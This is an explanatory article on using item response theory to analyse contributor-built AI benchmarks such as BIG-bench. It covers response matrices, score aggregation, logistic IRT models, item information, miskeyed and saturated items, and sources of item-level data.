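# Item response theory for large contributor-built AI benchmarks

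## Contributor-built benchmarks and what an average score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most published results give each model a single figure, its average score over the whole set. Some of the best-known benchmarks are contributor-built, meaning that many outside authors submit questions and a core team reviews and selects them. Examples include BIG-bench, a large set of language tasks from 2022, and Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 set of 2,500 questions from subject experts around the world. These benchmarks cover a far wider range of material than one team could, but their questions are uneven in subject, format, difficulty and quality.

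Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational testing. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate both each test-taker's ability and each question's characteristics. When researchers apply it to AI, the test-takers are AI models. IRT is appealing for contributor-built benchmarks because nobody can check thousands of specialist questions by hand, and the answers that models have already given contain evidence about the questions.

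### Items and the response matrix

An item is one scored question or task. If each model gets a row and each item a column, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the result is a response matrix. Here is an invented one with six models and five items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
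| Model 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Model 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Model 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A leaderboard shows only the last column. This leaves out the odd result on item 4, which the top three models all fail and the bottom three all pass. It also leaves out that models 3 and 4 get the same score by passing different items.

Real response matrices for AI benchmarks have far more questions than models. *Data*, a chapter of Stanford AIMS Lab's online textbook on AI measurement, lists 48 models by 12,257 questions for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 19 models by 1,792 questions for Humanity's Last Exam. School testing usually has far more test-takers than questions, with thousands of pupils answering a few dozen questions.

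On tests where an AI agent carries out a job in several steps, a row of the matrix often stands for a model plus its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts, so the score belongs to the pair. Entries can be fractions where the benchmark gives partial credit, and they can also be missing. The matrix for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that keeps adding problems, is only 88.8% full because older models were tested on earlier, shorter versions. Those gaps are not random, since newer models tend to be stronger.

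### How contributors built BIG-bench

*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a book that students at LMU Munich wrote as a seminar project, reports three complaints that the organisers of BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark) had about the language benchmarks of the time. The benchmarks fell out of use soon after models matched humans on them. They had narrow targets, often things that models could already do, so they could not reveal unexpected abilities. Many also relied on labels from people who were not experts and had not written the task.

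The remedy was an open call in which anybody could submit a task, and reviewers judged each submission against ten criteria. One of these, "Justification", required the author to explain why the task measured a capability worth quantifying. Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* reports 204 tasks. They ranged from software development and linguistics to games and social bias. The organisers collected human scores as a baseline, selected a smaller subset, BIG-bench Lite, that takes less compute to run, and continued to accept submissions for peer review after the release.

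Contributor-built benchmarks deliberately included small tasks so that a specialist could contribute a few dozen careful questions without running a large labelling project. This widened the range of topics. Small tasks were practical because models saw at most a handful of worked examples in the prompt, so a task needed no training data. However, scores on small tasks are less precise. For a model that gets half the answers right, the standard error of its score is about 11 percentage points on a task of 20 questions and about 1 point on a task of 2,000.

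Task formats varied as well. Most of the records that later researchers have used come from JSON tasks, which are lists of inputs with target answers. Programmatic tasks are small Python programs that query the model and score its responses. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, describes two ways to run even a plain question. In the generative setting, the model writes an answer. In the multiple-choice setting, the evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as its choice. The Gopher team used the multiple-choice setting because a written answer also depends on how the software samples words from the model.

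This variety is a practical problem for anyone who wants a clean matrix of results. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) assembled the public BIG-bench results for 51 models from six families. They dropped the programmatic tasks, the subtasks on which every model scored zero and the subtasks with fewer than 100 examples, and they kept only results in three scoring metrics. This left 134 tasks, divided into 313 subtasks. Each filter is sensible, but the contributions most likely to be removed are the small, unusual ones that the open call was meant to attract. Statistical findings about "BIG-bench" are usually findings about a filtered subset of it.

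Benchmark maintainers still use open calls for tasks, but with heavier review. For *SkillsBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents use written packages of know-how, 142 contributors submitted 400 candidate tasks, and maintainers picked the final set. Terminal-Bench, which gives agents computer jobs to carry out through a command line, launched version 3.0 in 2026 with 74 tasks from more than 100 contributors and reviewers. Each task passes several rounds of human and automated review, including trial runs by an agent that tries to cheat. Even so, the next version repaired 19 tasks and removed 8 others that had become too easy, that models refused, that had public solutions or that still had defects.

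### One number from many tasks

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, one with 900 arithmetic problems that require written answers and one with 100 legal questions that have four options each. Model A gets 80% of the arithmetic and 50% of the law right, while model B gets 50% and 80%. Model A scores higher if the organisers average over all 1,000 questions, but the models tie if they average the two task scores.

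| Way of computing the total | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Each task counts equally | 65 | 65 |
| Each question counts equally | 77 | 53 |
| Each task counts equally, after a correction for guessing | 57 | 62 |
| Each task counts equally, with a near-copy of the legal task added | 60 | 70 |

The models are the same in every line. If *w* is arithmetic's share of the total weight, A's lead over B is 30(2*w* − 1) points, so A leads when *w* is above one half and trails when it is below. Counting every question equally sets *w* at 0.9 only because the arithmetic author wrote more questions.

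BIG-bench uses the correction for guessing in the third line to put its tasks on a common scale. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives it as (raw − low)/(high − low), where "low" can be the score from random guessing and "high" is an upper bound. With four options, "low" is 25%, so A's 50% on law becomes 33% and B's 80% becomes 73%. According to the paper, the upper bound is harder to set. If one author sets "high" at the level of a human expert and another sets it at a perfect score, they give their tasks different weights, perhaps without noticing.

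The fourth line shows the effect of redundant tasks. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) treats each task as a voter and the total score as the election result, so two nearly identical tasks amount to one voter with two ballots. It notes that benchmark designers typically choose weights arbitrarily, and proposes computing them from how similar the tasks are. In an open call, redundancy can arise without bad intent, since ten volunteers who happen to like word puzzles may each submit one and give word puzzles ten votes.

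A plain mean implies that all the task metrics are of the same kind, as *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) observes, but BIG-bench tasks use different kinds. Exact string match gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, while BLEU and ROUGE give credit for words shared with a reference answer. Neither approach is always better. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) points out that exact match is the only sensible metric for unscrambling a word. The choice of metric does not always affect the conclusion, since the same paper found a sudden improvement with model size on three other tasks under every available metric. Still, a ROUGE score of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.5 are different achievements, and the mean treats them as equal. The tasks also differ in purpose, and it is not obvious that a measure of social bias should be averaged with a measure of arithmetic.

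An alternative is to average each model's ranks across tasks instead of its scores. This removes the problem of scales but ignores the size of each win, so a one-point win counts as much as a forty-point win. In the example above, it would give a tie. Any such rule is limited by disagreement between tasks. If A beat B on every task, no set of positive weights could put B ahead. Weights matter because tasks rank models differently, and contributor-built benchmarks are meant to include tasks whose rankings differ widely. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which surveys this literature, credits Zhang and Hardt with showing a trade-off of this kind between a benchmark's diversity and the stability of its rankings.

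The choice of tasks can reverse a comparison between real models. Ye and colleagues compared a 2-billion-parameter model from Google's BIG-G family with OpenAI's GPT-3 Large. Across the full BIG-bench, the GPT-3 model won 30.4% of the comparisons and lost 14.3%, with the rest tied. When Ye and colleagues instead predicted the full results from the two models' scores on 24 subtasks of BIG-bench Hard, a popular selection of difficult tasks, the GPT-3 model won only 9.8% and lost 20.1%. Predictions from another 24 subtasks, found by a computer search, restored the original order. This is a single pair of old models, chosen as an illustration, so it is little evidence of how often such reversals happen.

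### Two statistics for a single item

The simplest way to see what the average leaves out is to read the matrix by columns. The mean of a column is the item's proportion correct, the share of models that answered it correctly. In the small matrix above, it is 0.83 for item 1 and 0.33 for item 5.

The proportion correct is useful but easy to misread. It depends on the panel, which is the set of models that took the test. Nine in ten of this year's models may solve an item that no model solved three years ago, even though the item hasn't changed. A low value can mean that the question is hard or that the official answer is wrong, and on a four-option question, blind guessing would produce a value near 0.25. The proportion also doesn't show which models succeeded. Items 3 and 4 both have a proportion correct of 0.50, but the pattern of which models solve them is very different.

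The item–rest correlation shows that difference. It is the Pearson correlation, across models, between success on one item and the score on the other items. It is 0.45 for item 3 and −0.89 for item 4.

The item–total correlation is similar to the item–rest correlation, but it includes the item in the total score. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to look for faulty questions. The item's covariance with the total includes the item's own variance, which raises the correlation. For item 3, the item–total correlation is 0.78, while the item–rest correlation is 0.45. In a benchmark with thousands of questions, the difference almost disappears.

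Treating a model's total score as a full summary of its performance assumes that two models with the same total do not differ systematically. Truong and colleagues prove that this assumption implies a single underlying ability. If stronger models are more likely to succeed on every item, then success on each item must correlate positively with the total. A negative correlation therefore means there is a problem with either the item or the assumption.

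Item 4 may have a wrong official answer, so that the strong models lose the point for being right, or it may be a good question that tests a different skill, one in which models 4, 5 and 6 happen to be better. The statistic can't be used to tell these cases apart. In a benchmark with ninety mathematics items and ten on poetry, "the rest of the test" is mostly mathematics, so a good poetry question may look defective only because poetry items are outnumbered.

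The highest correlation an item can reach falls as the proportion of models that solve it moves away from one half. If the models' scores follow a bell curve, the maximum is about 0.80 when half the models solve the item and about 0.47 when 95% do, so easy and hard items look weaker than they are. When every model solves the item, its column has no variation and the correlation is undefined. Panels are also small, which makes the correlation noisy. With 19 models, the number in the matrix for Humanity's Last Exam, chance alone moves a correlation near zero by about 0.24 in either direction.

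### Whether the score supports the claim

People use benchmark scores as evidence of whether a model can do mathematics or write working software, and seldom care about the particular questions. Validity refers to whether a score supports the claim someone bases on it. The hidden property in the claim, such as mathematical ability, is called the construct.

A score can be precise without being valid. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives the example of a coding benchmark that ranks models almost the same way on every run but takes its questions from a popular tutorial site. If the top models are the ones trained on that site, the benchmark measures memory of particular solutions. Adding questions from the same site would only make that measurement more precise.

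The chapter separates two ways in which a score can go wrong. The first is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the construct, such as a habit of picking option A, affects scores on many items at once. The second is construct underrepresentation, where the items cover only part of what the test is meant to measure. A benchmark built through an open call seems especially prone to this second problem because its coverage depends on who volunteered, whereas a school examination normally starts from a written plan of its content.

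Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that even if individual benchmarks have problems, many separate measurements of mathematical reasoning should improve the estimate of it, by the law of large numbers. This works for independent errors but not for shared ones. If a thousand multiple-choice items all favour models that tend to choose option A, each item adds to the bias. Independent errors can also do harm when scores are close. Truong and colleagues cite GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which roughly 5% were invalid. After the corrections, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second place.

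An average cannot reveal problems of this kind, so Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Position*, call for benchmark builders to release results item by item. Builders often don't, and the Stanford AIMS Lab reports that most leaderboards for medical benchmarks publish only overall accuracy.

Where the full matrix exists, analysts can use it to examine three questions. The first is which items carry signal, meaning that abler models are more likely to get them right. The second is which items are saturated, with nearly every model of interest answering correctly, or noisy because of guessing, vague wording or a wrong official answer. The third is whether the total score measures one coherent ability or a mix of abilities that depends on which items contributors submitted.

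## How item response theory describes questions and models

The proportion correct and the item–rest correlation summarise answers that one panel has already given. IRT adds a hypothesis about how those answers arise. It assigns each AI model an ability, written θ (theta), and each item a few numbers, and uses these to compute the chance that the model answers the item correctly. The item's characteristic curve plots this chance against ability. The common versions of IRT use one to four numbers for each item.

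### From one parameter to four

The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic (1PL), or Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Each item has only a difficulty, *b*, and the chance of success, *P*, depends on how far a model's ability lies above or below it:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, *P* is 0.5. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model three units above it succeeds 95% of the time.

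The odds of success, P/(1 − P), equal exp(θ − b). The ratio of two models' odds on the same item is exp(θ₁ − θ₂), which doesn't depend on the item's difficulty. A model whose ability is one unit higher therefore has about 2.7 times the odds of success on every item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the online textbook, shows that under the 1PL, the number of correct answers contains all the information the answers give about ability, so the ability estimate doesn't depend on which items a model solved. If all items share one rising curve in θ − b, only the logistic curve has this property. The chapter concludes that evaluators should check whether the 1PL fits their data before they trust an average score.

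The two-parameter logistic (2PL) lets items differ in discrimination, *a*:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The curve has a slope of *a*/4 at its steepest point. A model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 82% of the time when *a* is 1.5, but only 55% of the time when *a* is 0.2. Curves with different slopes also cross, so the item that is harder for a weak model may be easier for a strong one. For example, if an item with *a* = 1.5 and an item with *a* = 0.2 both have *b* = 0, a model at θ = −2 has a 5% chance of success on the first and 40% on the second, while a model at θ = 2 has 95% and 60%.

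Under the 2PL, each correct answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. In the small matrix above, models 3 and 4 both scored three, but model 3 solved item 3 and model 4 solved item 4. If item 3 has a discrimination of 1.0 and item 4 has 0.2, model 3 gets the higher ability estimate. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) reports the same effect in a language test, where some people with more correct answers received lower ability estimates.

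The three-parameter logistic (3PL) adds a floor, *c*, because even a very weak model gets some multiple-choice questions right:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four equally tempting options, the floor *c* is about 0.25. The difficulty is now the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is halfway between the floor and 1, which is 0.625 here. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, note that the floor falls below the random-guessing rate when models regularly choose the same wrong option.

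The four-parameter logistic (4PL) adds a ceiling, *d*:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Psychometricians introduced the ceiling to allow for able people who sometimes get easy questions wrong. On an AI benchmark, a low ceiling means that even very strong models are unlikely to match the official answer. Land and Bikel give three possible reasons: the official answer is wrong, the question has no single best answer, or the question is too hard for even the best models in the panel. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues call the ceiling an item's feasibility in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021). Their example is the question "who was the first president" with the official answer Rajendra Prasad. A model that knows the first president of every country still has to guess that the question is about India.

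The table follows one item with *b* = 0 as each parameter comes in.

| Version | θ = −3 | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2PL, with a = 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 3PL, with c = 0.25 as well | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 4PL, with d = 0.90 as well | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Extra parameters let the curve fit the data more closely, but each one has to be estimated from the panel's answers. Estimating the floor requires answers from weak models, and estimating the ceiling requires answers from strong ones. If the panel lacks either kind, the corresponding estimate is close to a guess.

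Stanford AIMS Lab points out that evaluators can ask an AI model the same question many times, with random sampling switched on, and count the successes to estimate its chance of answering correctly. This doesn't work with people, who remember the question and get tired. If the true chance is 0.7, a hundred tries estimate it with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Most response matrices hold only one answer from each model per item, and *P* is then easier to interpret as the share of models at that ability that would get the item right.

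### A scale with no natural zero or unit

Only the product a(θ − b) enters the formula, and many sets of numbers give the same product. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. Neither does multiplying all the abilities and difficulties by ten and dividing all the discriminations by ten. A model at θ = 1 has an 82% chance on an item with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, and a model at θ = 110 has the same chance on an item with *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 100. No amount of data can show which description is right. (In the 1PL the slope is the same for every item, which pins down the unit and leaves only the zero free.)

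Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention, usually by giving the abilities in a reference group a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lalor and colleagues used the people who took their test as the reference group, so an ability of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above the average person in that group. Land and Bikel used their panel of AI models. Their fitting procedure includes a penalty that pulls the panel's mean ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

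When the reference group is a panel of AI models, abilities and discriminations depend on which models are in the panel. Suppose a researcher doubles a panel by adding weaker models whose abilities average −2, with a standard deviation of 1. On the old scale, the enlarged panel has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. After rescaling to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a model's ability of 1 becomes 1.41 and an item's discrimination of 1.5 becomes 2.12, although neither the model nor the item has changed. Abilities and discriminations from two papers are comparable only if shared items or models link the two scales.

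The sign is also a convention. Reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination doesn't change any model's chance of answering an item correctly. Researchers choose the direction that gives most items positive discrimination, so a negative value means that models with higher ability are less likely to answer the item correctly, the opposite of most items in the benchmark.

Abilities, like temperatures in degrees Celsius, can be compared by difference but not by ratio, so a model at θ = 2 is not twice as able as a model at θ = 1. Psychometricians disagree about whether even the differences are meaningful outside the 1PL. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that under the 2PL, a given gap in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a factor that depends on the item, so the data contain no common unit and the analyst has to supply one. The chapter also gives the opposing view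 that a 2PL that fits is good enough for ranking models and choosing items, and that deleting items until the slopes match discards evidence about which items discriminate. The second view is more practical for a contributor-built benchmark, because hundreds of contributors are unlikely to write items that all have the same slope.

### Information

Information measures how much an answer to an item narrows the estimate of ability. It varies with ability, and for the 2PL it is

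I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The factor P(1 − P) reaches its maximum of 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely, and shrinks towards zero as the outcome becomes certain. The factor *a*² appears because a steep curve turns a small difference in ability into a large difference in the chance of success.

A model at θ = 1 has a 0.818 chance of correctly answering an item with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, so the item's information is 2.25 × 0.818 × 0.182, or about 0.336. At θ = 4 the chance is 0.9975 and the information is about 0.0056, about one-sixtieth as much. An item with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0 provides only about 0.01 at θ = 1, but its information hardly varies with ability, so at θ = 4 it is slightly more useful than the first item.

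The test information function is the sum of the information from all the items at each ability level. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of this sum.

| Item and ability | Information from one item | Standard error from 100 such items |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, b = 0, at θ = 1 | 0.336 | 0.17 |
| a = 1.5, b = 0, at θ = 4 | 0.0056 | 1.34 |
| a = 0.2, b = 0, at θ = 1 | 0.0099 | 1.00 |
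| a = 0.2, b = 0, at θ = 4 | 0.0086 | 1.08 |

On a scale where the panel's standard deviation is 1, a standard error of 1.34 is larger than the typical difference between models. A benchmark would need about 6,000 of the steep items to measure a model at θ = 4 as precisely as 100 of them measure a model at θ = 1. A benchmark's precision therefore depends on the ability of the model being measured, so a benchmark that separated last year's models well may be too imprecise for this year's.

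Precision can also dip in the middle of the range. Rodriguez and colleagues imagine a test with a third of its items at difficulties between 0 and 1, a third between 2 and 3, and a third between 6 and 7. The leader, Ken, has an ability of 4. They argue that a challenger cannot reliably overtake Ken until its ability exceeds 6, because the test has no items between 4 and 6 that the challenger could solve and Ken could not.

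Guessing lowers information, especially about weak models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks*, give the formula for the 4PL:

I(θ) = a²(P − c)²(d − P)² / ((d − c)²P(1 − P))

For a question with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, raising the floor from 0 to 0.25 reduces the information at θ = 0 from 0.56 to 0.34. At θ = −2, the information falls from 0.10 to 0.013 because most of a weak model's correct answers are lucky guesses.

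### Four reasons an item may be of little use

The table shows four items that would add little information to an average score if the models of interest have abilities between 3 and 5.

| Item | a | b | Chance at θ = 3 | Chance at θ = 4 | Chance at θ = 5 | Information at θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 1.5 | 0 | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.0056 |
| Too hard | 1.5 | 8 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.0056 |
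| Noisy | 0.2 | 0 | 65% | 69% | 73% | 0.0086 |
| Miskeyed | −1.5 | 4 | 82% | 50% | 18% | 0.56 |

The saturated item is a good question that is too easy for these models. It still separates weaker models, so whether to keep it depends on whom the benchmark is for. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes ceiling saturation, where the two or three strongest models score around 95% or more, from discriminative saturation, where most models score above 90%. The paper argues that only discriminative saturation makes a benchmark obsolete. A buyer choosing among small, cheap models would probably agree, but a laboratory comparing its two best models needs items hard enough to separate them.

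The too-hard item gives exactly as little information as the saturated one, but it should become more useful as models improve. The noisy item's information is at most 0.01 at every ability, so it won't become more useful with stronger or weaker models. Vague wording or an unreliable scoring rule could produce such a flat curve. Lalor and colleagues dropped a sentence pair about a couple standing back to back because its curve was almost flat across the range of ability where most people fall.

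Discrimination can separate a hard item from a noisy one even when the same proportion of systems solves each. Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues (2016), in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, consider an item that only 10% of the systems solve. Its fitted discrimination would be high if those were the most competent systems in the panel, and near zero if success were unrelated to competence.

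The miskeyed item has by far the highest information in the table because the formula squares *a*, which removes the minus sign. A strong model's failure on this item is as predictable as its success on a good one. In an average score, however, weaker models are more likely to earn the point for this item. The analyst can see this in the fit only by allowing negative discrimination, as Rodriguez and colleagues did to find bad items. If the software forces *a* to be positive, the closest curve is nearly flat, and the item looks noisy. A 4PL can also describe the falling curve by setting the ceiling below the floor.

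These cases can be impossible to separate when the panel is too uniform. If every model solves an item, the answers fit both a steep item with low difficulty and a flat item with extremely low difficulty. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, report that the answers do not constrain the discrimination of such items. In their data, 4% of the items had only correct or only incorrect answers. If every model fails an item, the answers cannot show whether the item is too hard or its answer key is wrong.

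### Three assumptions in a mixed benchmark

All four versions assume that one ability explains the systematic differences between models (unidimensionality), that higher ability never lowers the chance of success (monotonicity), and that answers to different items are unrelated once ability is taken into account (local independence). Zhou and colleagues write that unidimensionality and monotonicity generally hold for AI benchmarks. That is less safe to assume for a benchmark that hundreds of authors assembled from unrelated subjects.

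A hypothetical benchmark has 90 mathematics items and 10 coding items, all with a difficulty of 1. Model A has an ability of 2 in mathematics and 0 in coding, and model B has the reverse. Under the 1PL, A solves 73% of the mathematics items and 27% of the coding items, and B solves 27% and 73%. A therefore gets about 68 items right and B about 32. A single-ability fit places A far above B and, because its curves rise with ability, wrongly predicts that A will also do better on coding.

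The 2PL can make this worse. If coding ability is only weakly correlated with mathematical ability across the panel, the coding items get low discriminations. They then count for less than the 10% they would have in a plain average, and θ becomes a mathematics score labeled as something more general. If models that are better at coding also tend to be better at mathematics, one ability describes both skills well enough, even though they are different. Whether a benchmark is unidimensional therefore depends on the models as well as the questions, and analysts can test for it formally.

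Monotonicity fails when models with some ability do worse on a question than models with less. For example, a two-option question might repeat a famous riddle with one crucial detail changed. Weak models guess and are right 50% of the time, middling models recite the famous answer and are right 20% of the time, and strong models notice the change and are right 90% of the time. A logistic curve cannot fall and then rise. If the three groups are equally large, the closest curve that never falls gives both weak and middling models a 35% chance of success. Under that curve, a correct answer is equally likely to come from either group, when it is actually more likely to come from a weak model than a middling one. Lalor and colleagues removed an item of this kind, a pair of sentences about a man on stilts, because the proportion of people who got it right did not rise steadily with ability.

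Local independence fails when items share something besides the ability they measure. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the examples of questions about the same reading passage and questions that share a prompt template. A contributed task often has one author, one layout and one scoring script, so a model that misreads the layout may fail fifty items for that one reason.

Near-copies of an item mainly make the ability estimate look more precise than it is. Five items with *a* = 1.5 and *b* equal to the model's ability should give information of 5 × 0.56 = 2.8 and a standard error of 0.60. If a model always passes or fails all five together, they provide only as much information as one item, and the true standard error is 1.33, more than twice the reported value. The close agreement between copies also tends to raise their estimated discriminations, which gives them more influence on θ. Analysts can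 look for such clusters by checking whether pairs of items remain correlated after accounting for ability.

Items also stay correlated after the fit when the formula omits an ability they share. If a single θ mostly reflects mathematics, two coding items stay correlated after the fit has removed its effect, because the same models do unexpectedly well on both. The usual remedy is to add the missing ability to the formula.

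### Ability as a vector

In multidimensional IRT, each model has several abilities, θ₁ to θ_K, and each item has a discrimination for each of them:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + a_Kθ_K − δ)))

Here δ (delta) sets the overall difficulty. With a single ability, δ equals *ab* and the formula is the 4PL again.

Let θ₁ be mathematics and θ₂ coding, with model A at (2, 0), model B at (0, 2), a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. A mathematics item with discriminations (1.5, 0) and δ = 1.5 gives A an 82% chance of answering correctly and B an 18% chance. A coding item with discriminations (0, 1.5) and the same δ reverses these chances. The formula now describes both models correctly, but it no longer ranks one above the other.

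Models A and B each have a 50% chance of correctly answering an item that draws on both skills, with discriminations (1, 1) and δ = 2, as does a model with abilities (1, 1). The formula adds the abilities together, so strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. That is reasonable for a problem with two routes to the answer, but less convincing for a program that needs both a correct formula and working code, since a model that cannot write code will fail however good its mathematics is.

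With several abilities, the axes are arbitrary, as are the zero and the unit. Turning both axes by 45 degrees moves model A from (2, 0) to (1.41, −1.41) and the mathematics item's discriminations from (1.5, 0) to (1.06, −1.06), but the chance of success is still 82%. The new axes fit the data equally well, but one measures mathematics and coding together and the other measures the difference between them. Software picks a rotation by some rule, usually one that links each item to as few abilities as possible. A person then has to look at the items and decide what each axis means.

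### First uses in machine learning

Lalor and colleagues believed they were the first to bring IRT to natural language processing, and their test-takers were people. They took 180 items from SNLI, a dataset in which each item is a pair of sentences and the task is to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. About 1,000 online workers labelled each half of the set. The analysis found three abilities, one for each label, because a single ability did not fit the responses. The researchers therefore built a separate scale for each label and kept 124 of the 180 items.

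They then estimated a neural network's ability on these human scales. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and all five original annotators had agreed on the label, the network was 96.5% accurate but only at the 45th percentile of the workers, because people found these pairs easy too. On contradictions where one annotator had disagreed, it was 78.9% accurate and at the 96th percentile. On contradictions with full agreement, its accuracy was nine points higher, at 87.9%, but its estimated ability was similar (1.5 against 1.8) because the IRT scale had largely accounted for the difference in difficulty between the two sets.

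In a 2016 paper, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used 128 classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, as the test-takers instead of people. The classifiers came from 15 families of methods. The items were individual data points, including an artificial set of 200 to which the researchers had added 10% random noise. The fitted difficulty correlated well with the proportion of classifiers that got a point right, so the paper concentrated on discrimination and guessing, which were harder to interpret. Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues (2019) developed this work into a longer journal article, *Item response theory in AI*. Vania and colleagues cite the 2019 article for the warning that a panel of only strong systems can give a poor fit. *Novel Applications of Item Response Theory for Analysing Data Set Complexity* later treated 509 whole datasets as the items.

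Rodriguez and colleagues applied IRT to the public leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which a system must find the answer to a question in a passage or recognise that the passage doesn't contain one. They had the answers of 161 systems to 11,873 questions. When they hid 10% of the answers, IRT predicted them better than a regression that could also use the text of the questions, and a version of IRT with several abilities for each system did better than the versions with one. They also ranked the systems on two separate samples of questions, and the two IRT rankings agreed more closely than the two accuracy rankings did, especially when the samples were small.

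The team then inspected 60 questions by hand. Questions with negative discrimination had errors much more often than those in most of the other groups. The question with the most negative discrimination was about why demand for rentals had decreased, and its official answer was that demand for higher-quality housing had increased. The evidence is limited because each group had ten questions and the three annotators agreed only modestly about which ones were faulty.

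Vania and colleagues compared whole datasets on a common scale by fitting a single 3PL to 29 English-language test sets. They used 90 sets of answers, from 18 models each saved at five stages of training. For each item they measured headroom, the slope of its curve at the ability of the best model. (Under the 2PL, this slope is the information divided by *a*.) Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO had the most headroom, while SNLI, MNLI and CommitmentBank were close to saturated. Leaving out the four strongest models barely changed the headroom scores (correlation 0.955).

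Datasets in which the model selects a stretch of text had the highest discrimination. Vania and colleagues suggest that this may be because there are more possible answers, and they warn that high discrimination does not make the format a better test of understanding. They did not examine whether the datasets measured the skills they were meant to measure.

They recommended repeating such an analysis as models improve. For example, HellaSwag was among the datasets with the most room for progress in 2021, but it was among the comparatively easy ones when Zhou and colleagues fitted a 4PL to the answers of 12 newer models on 11 benchmarks. Across all 11 benchmarks, the hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the strongest models had abilities well above 3.0.

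## Collecting responses and estimating the parameters

The formulas above treat abilities and item parameters as known, but in practice an analyst has to estimate them by finding the values that best fit a table of answers. How trustworthy these estimates are depends on how evaluators scored the answers, which models are in the panel and how the software fits the curves.

### Where the answers come from

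Benchmark builders often publish only averages, but some individual answers are public. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. A complete table with one response per model and item would hold about 71 million responses, so roughly 85% of it is empty. Each dataset covers between 11 and 252 models. For IRT, the number of models per dataset matters more than the archive's total size, because an item's parameters depend on the answers to that item.

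For each response, OpenEval keeps the original question, the prompt the model received, the model's settings, the output and one or more scores. An analyst who doubts a score can therefore inspect the prompt or grade the output again. Published questions and answers may end up in training data, but the paper argues that this risk is manageable and smaller than the harm from decisions based on poorly validated scores.

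Some leaderboards also publish answers item by item. Many of the large panels in IRT studies come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran for models with downloadable weights. The team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, publishes task-by-task results for every submission.

### From outputs to zeros and ones

A scoring rule turns each output into an entry in the matrix. The 11 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues analysed score outputs by exact match with the reference answer, by tests that a program must pass, or by using another language model as a judge. Each method produces different errors. For example, exact match may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and a judge may accept a fluent wrong answer. Consistently misreading one model's format lowers that model's ability estimate, while misreading every model's answer to one item raises the item's difficulty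 estimate. In the matrix alone, both errors look the same as real failures.

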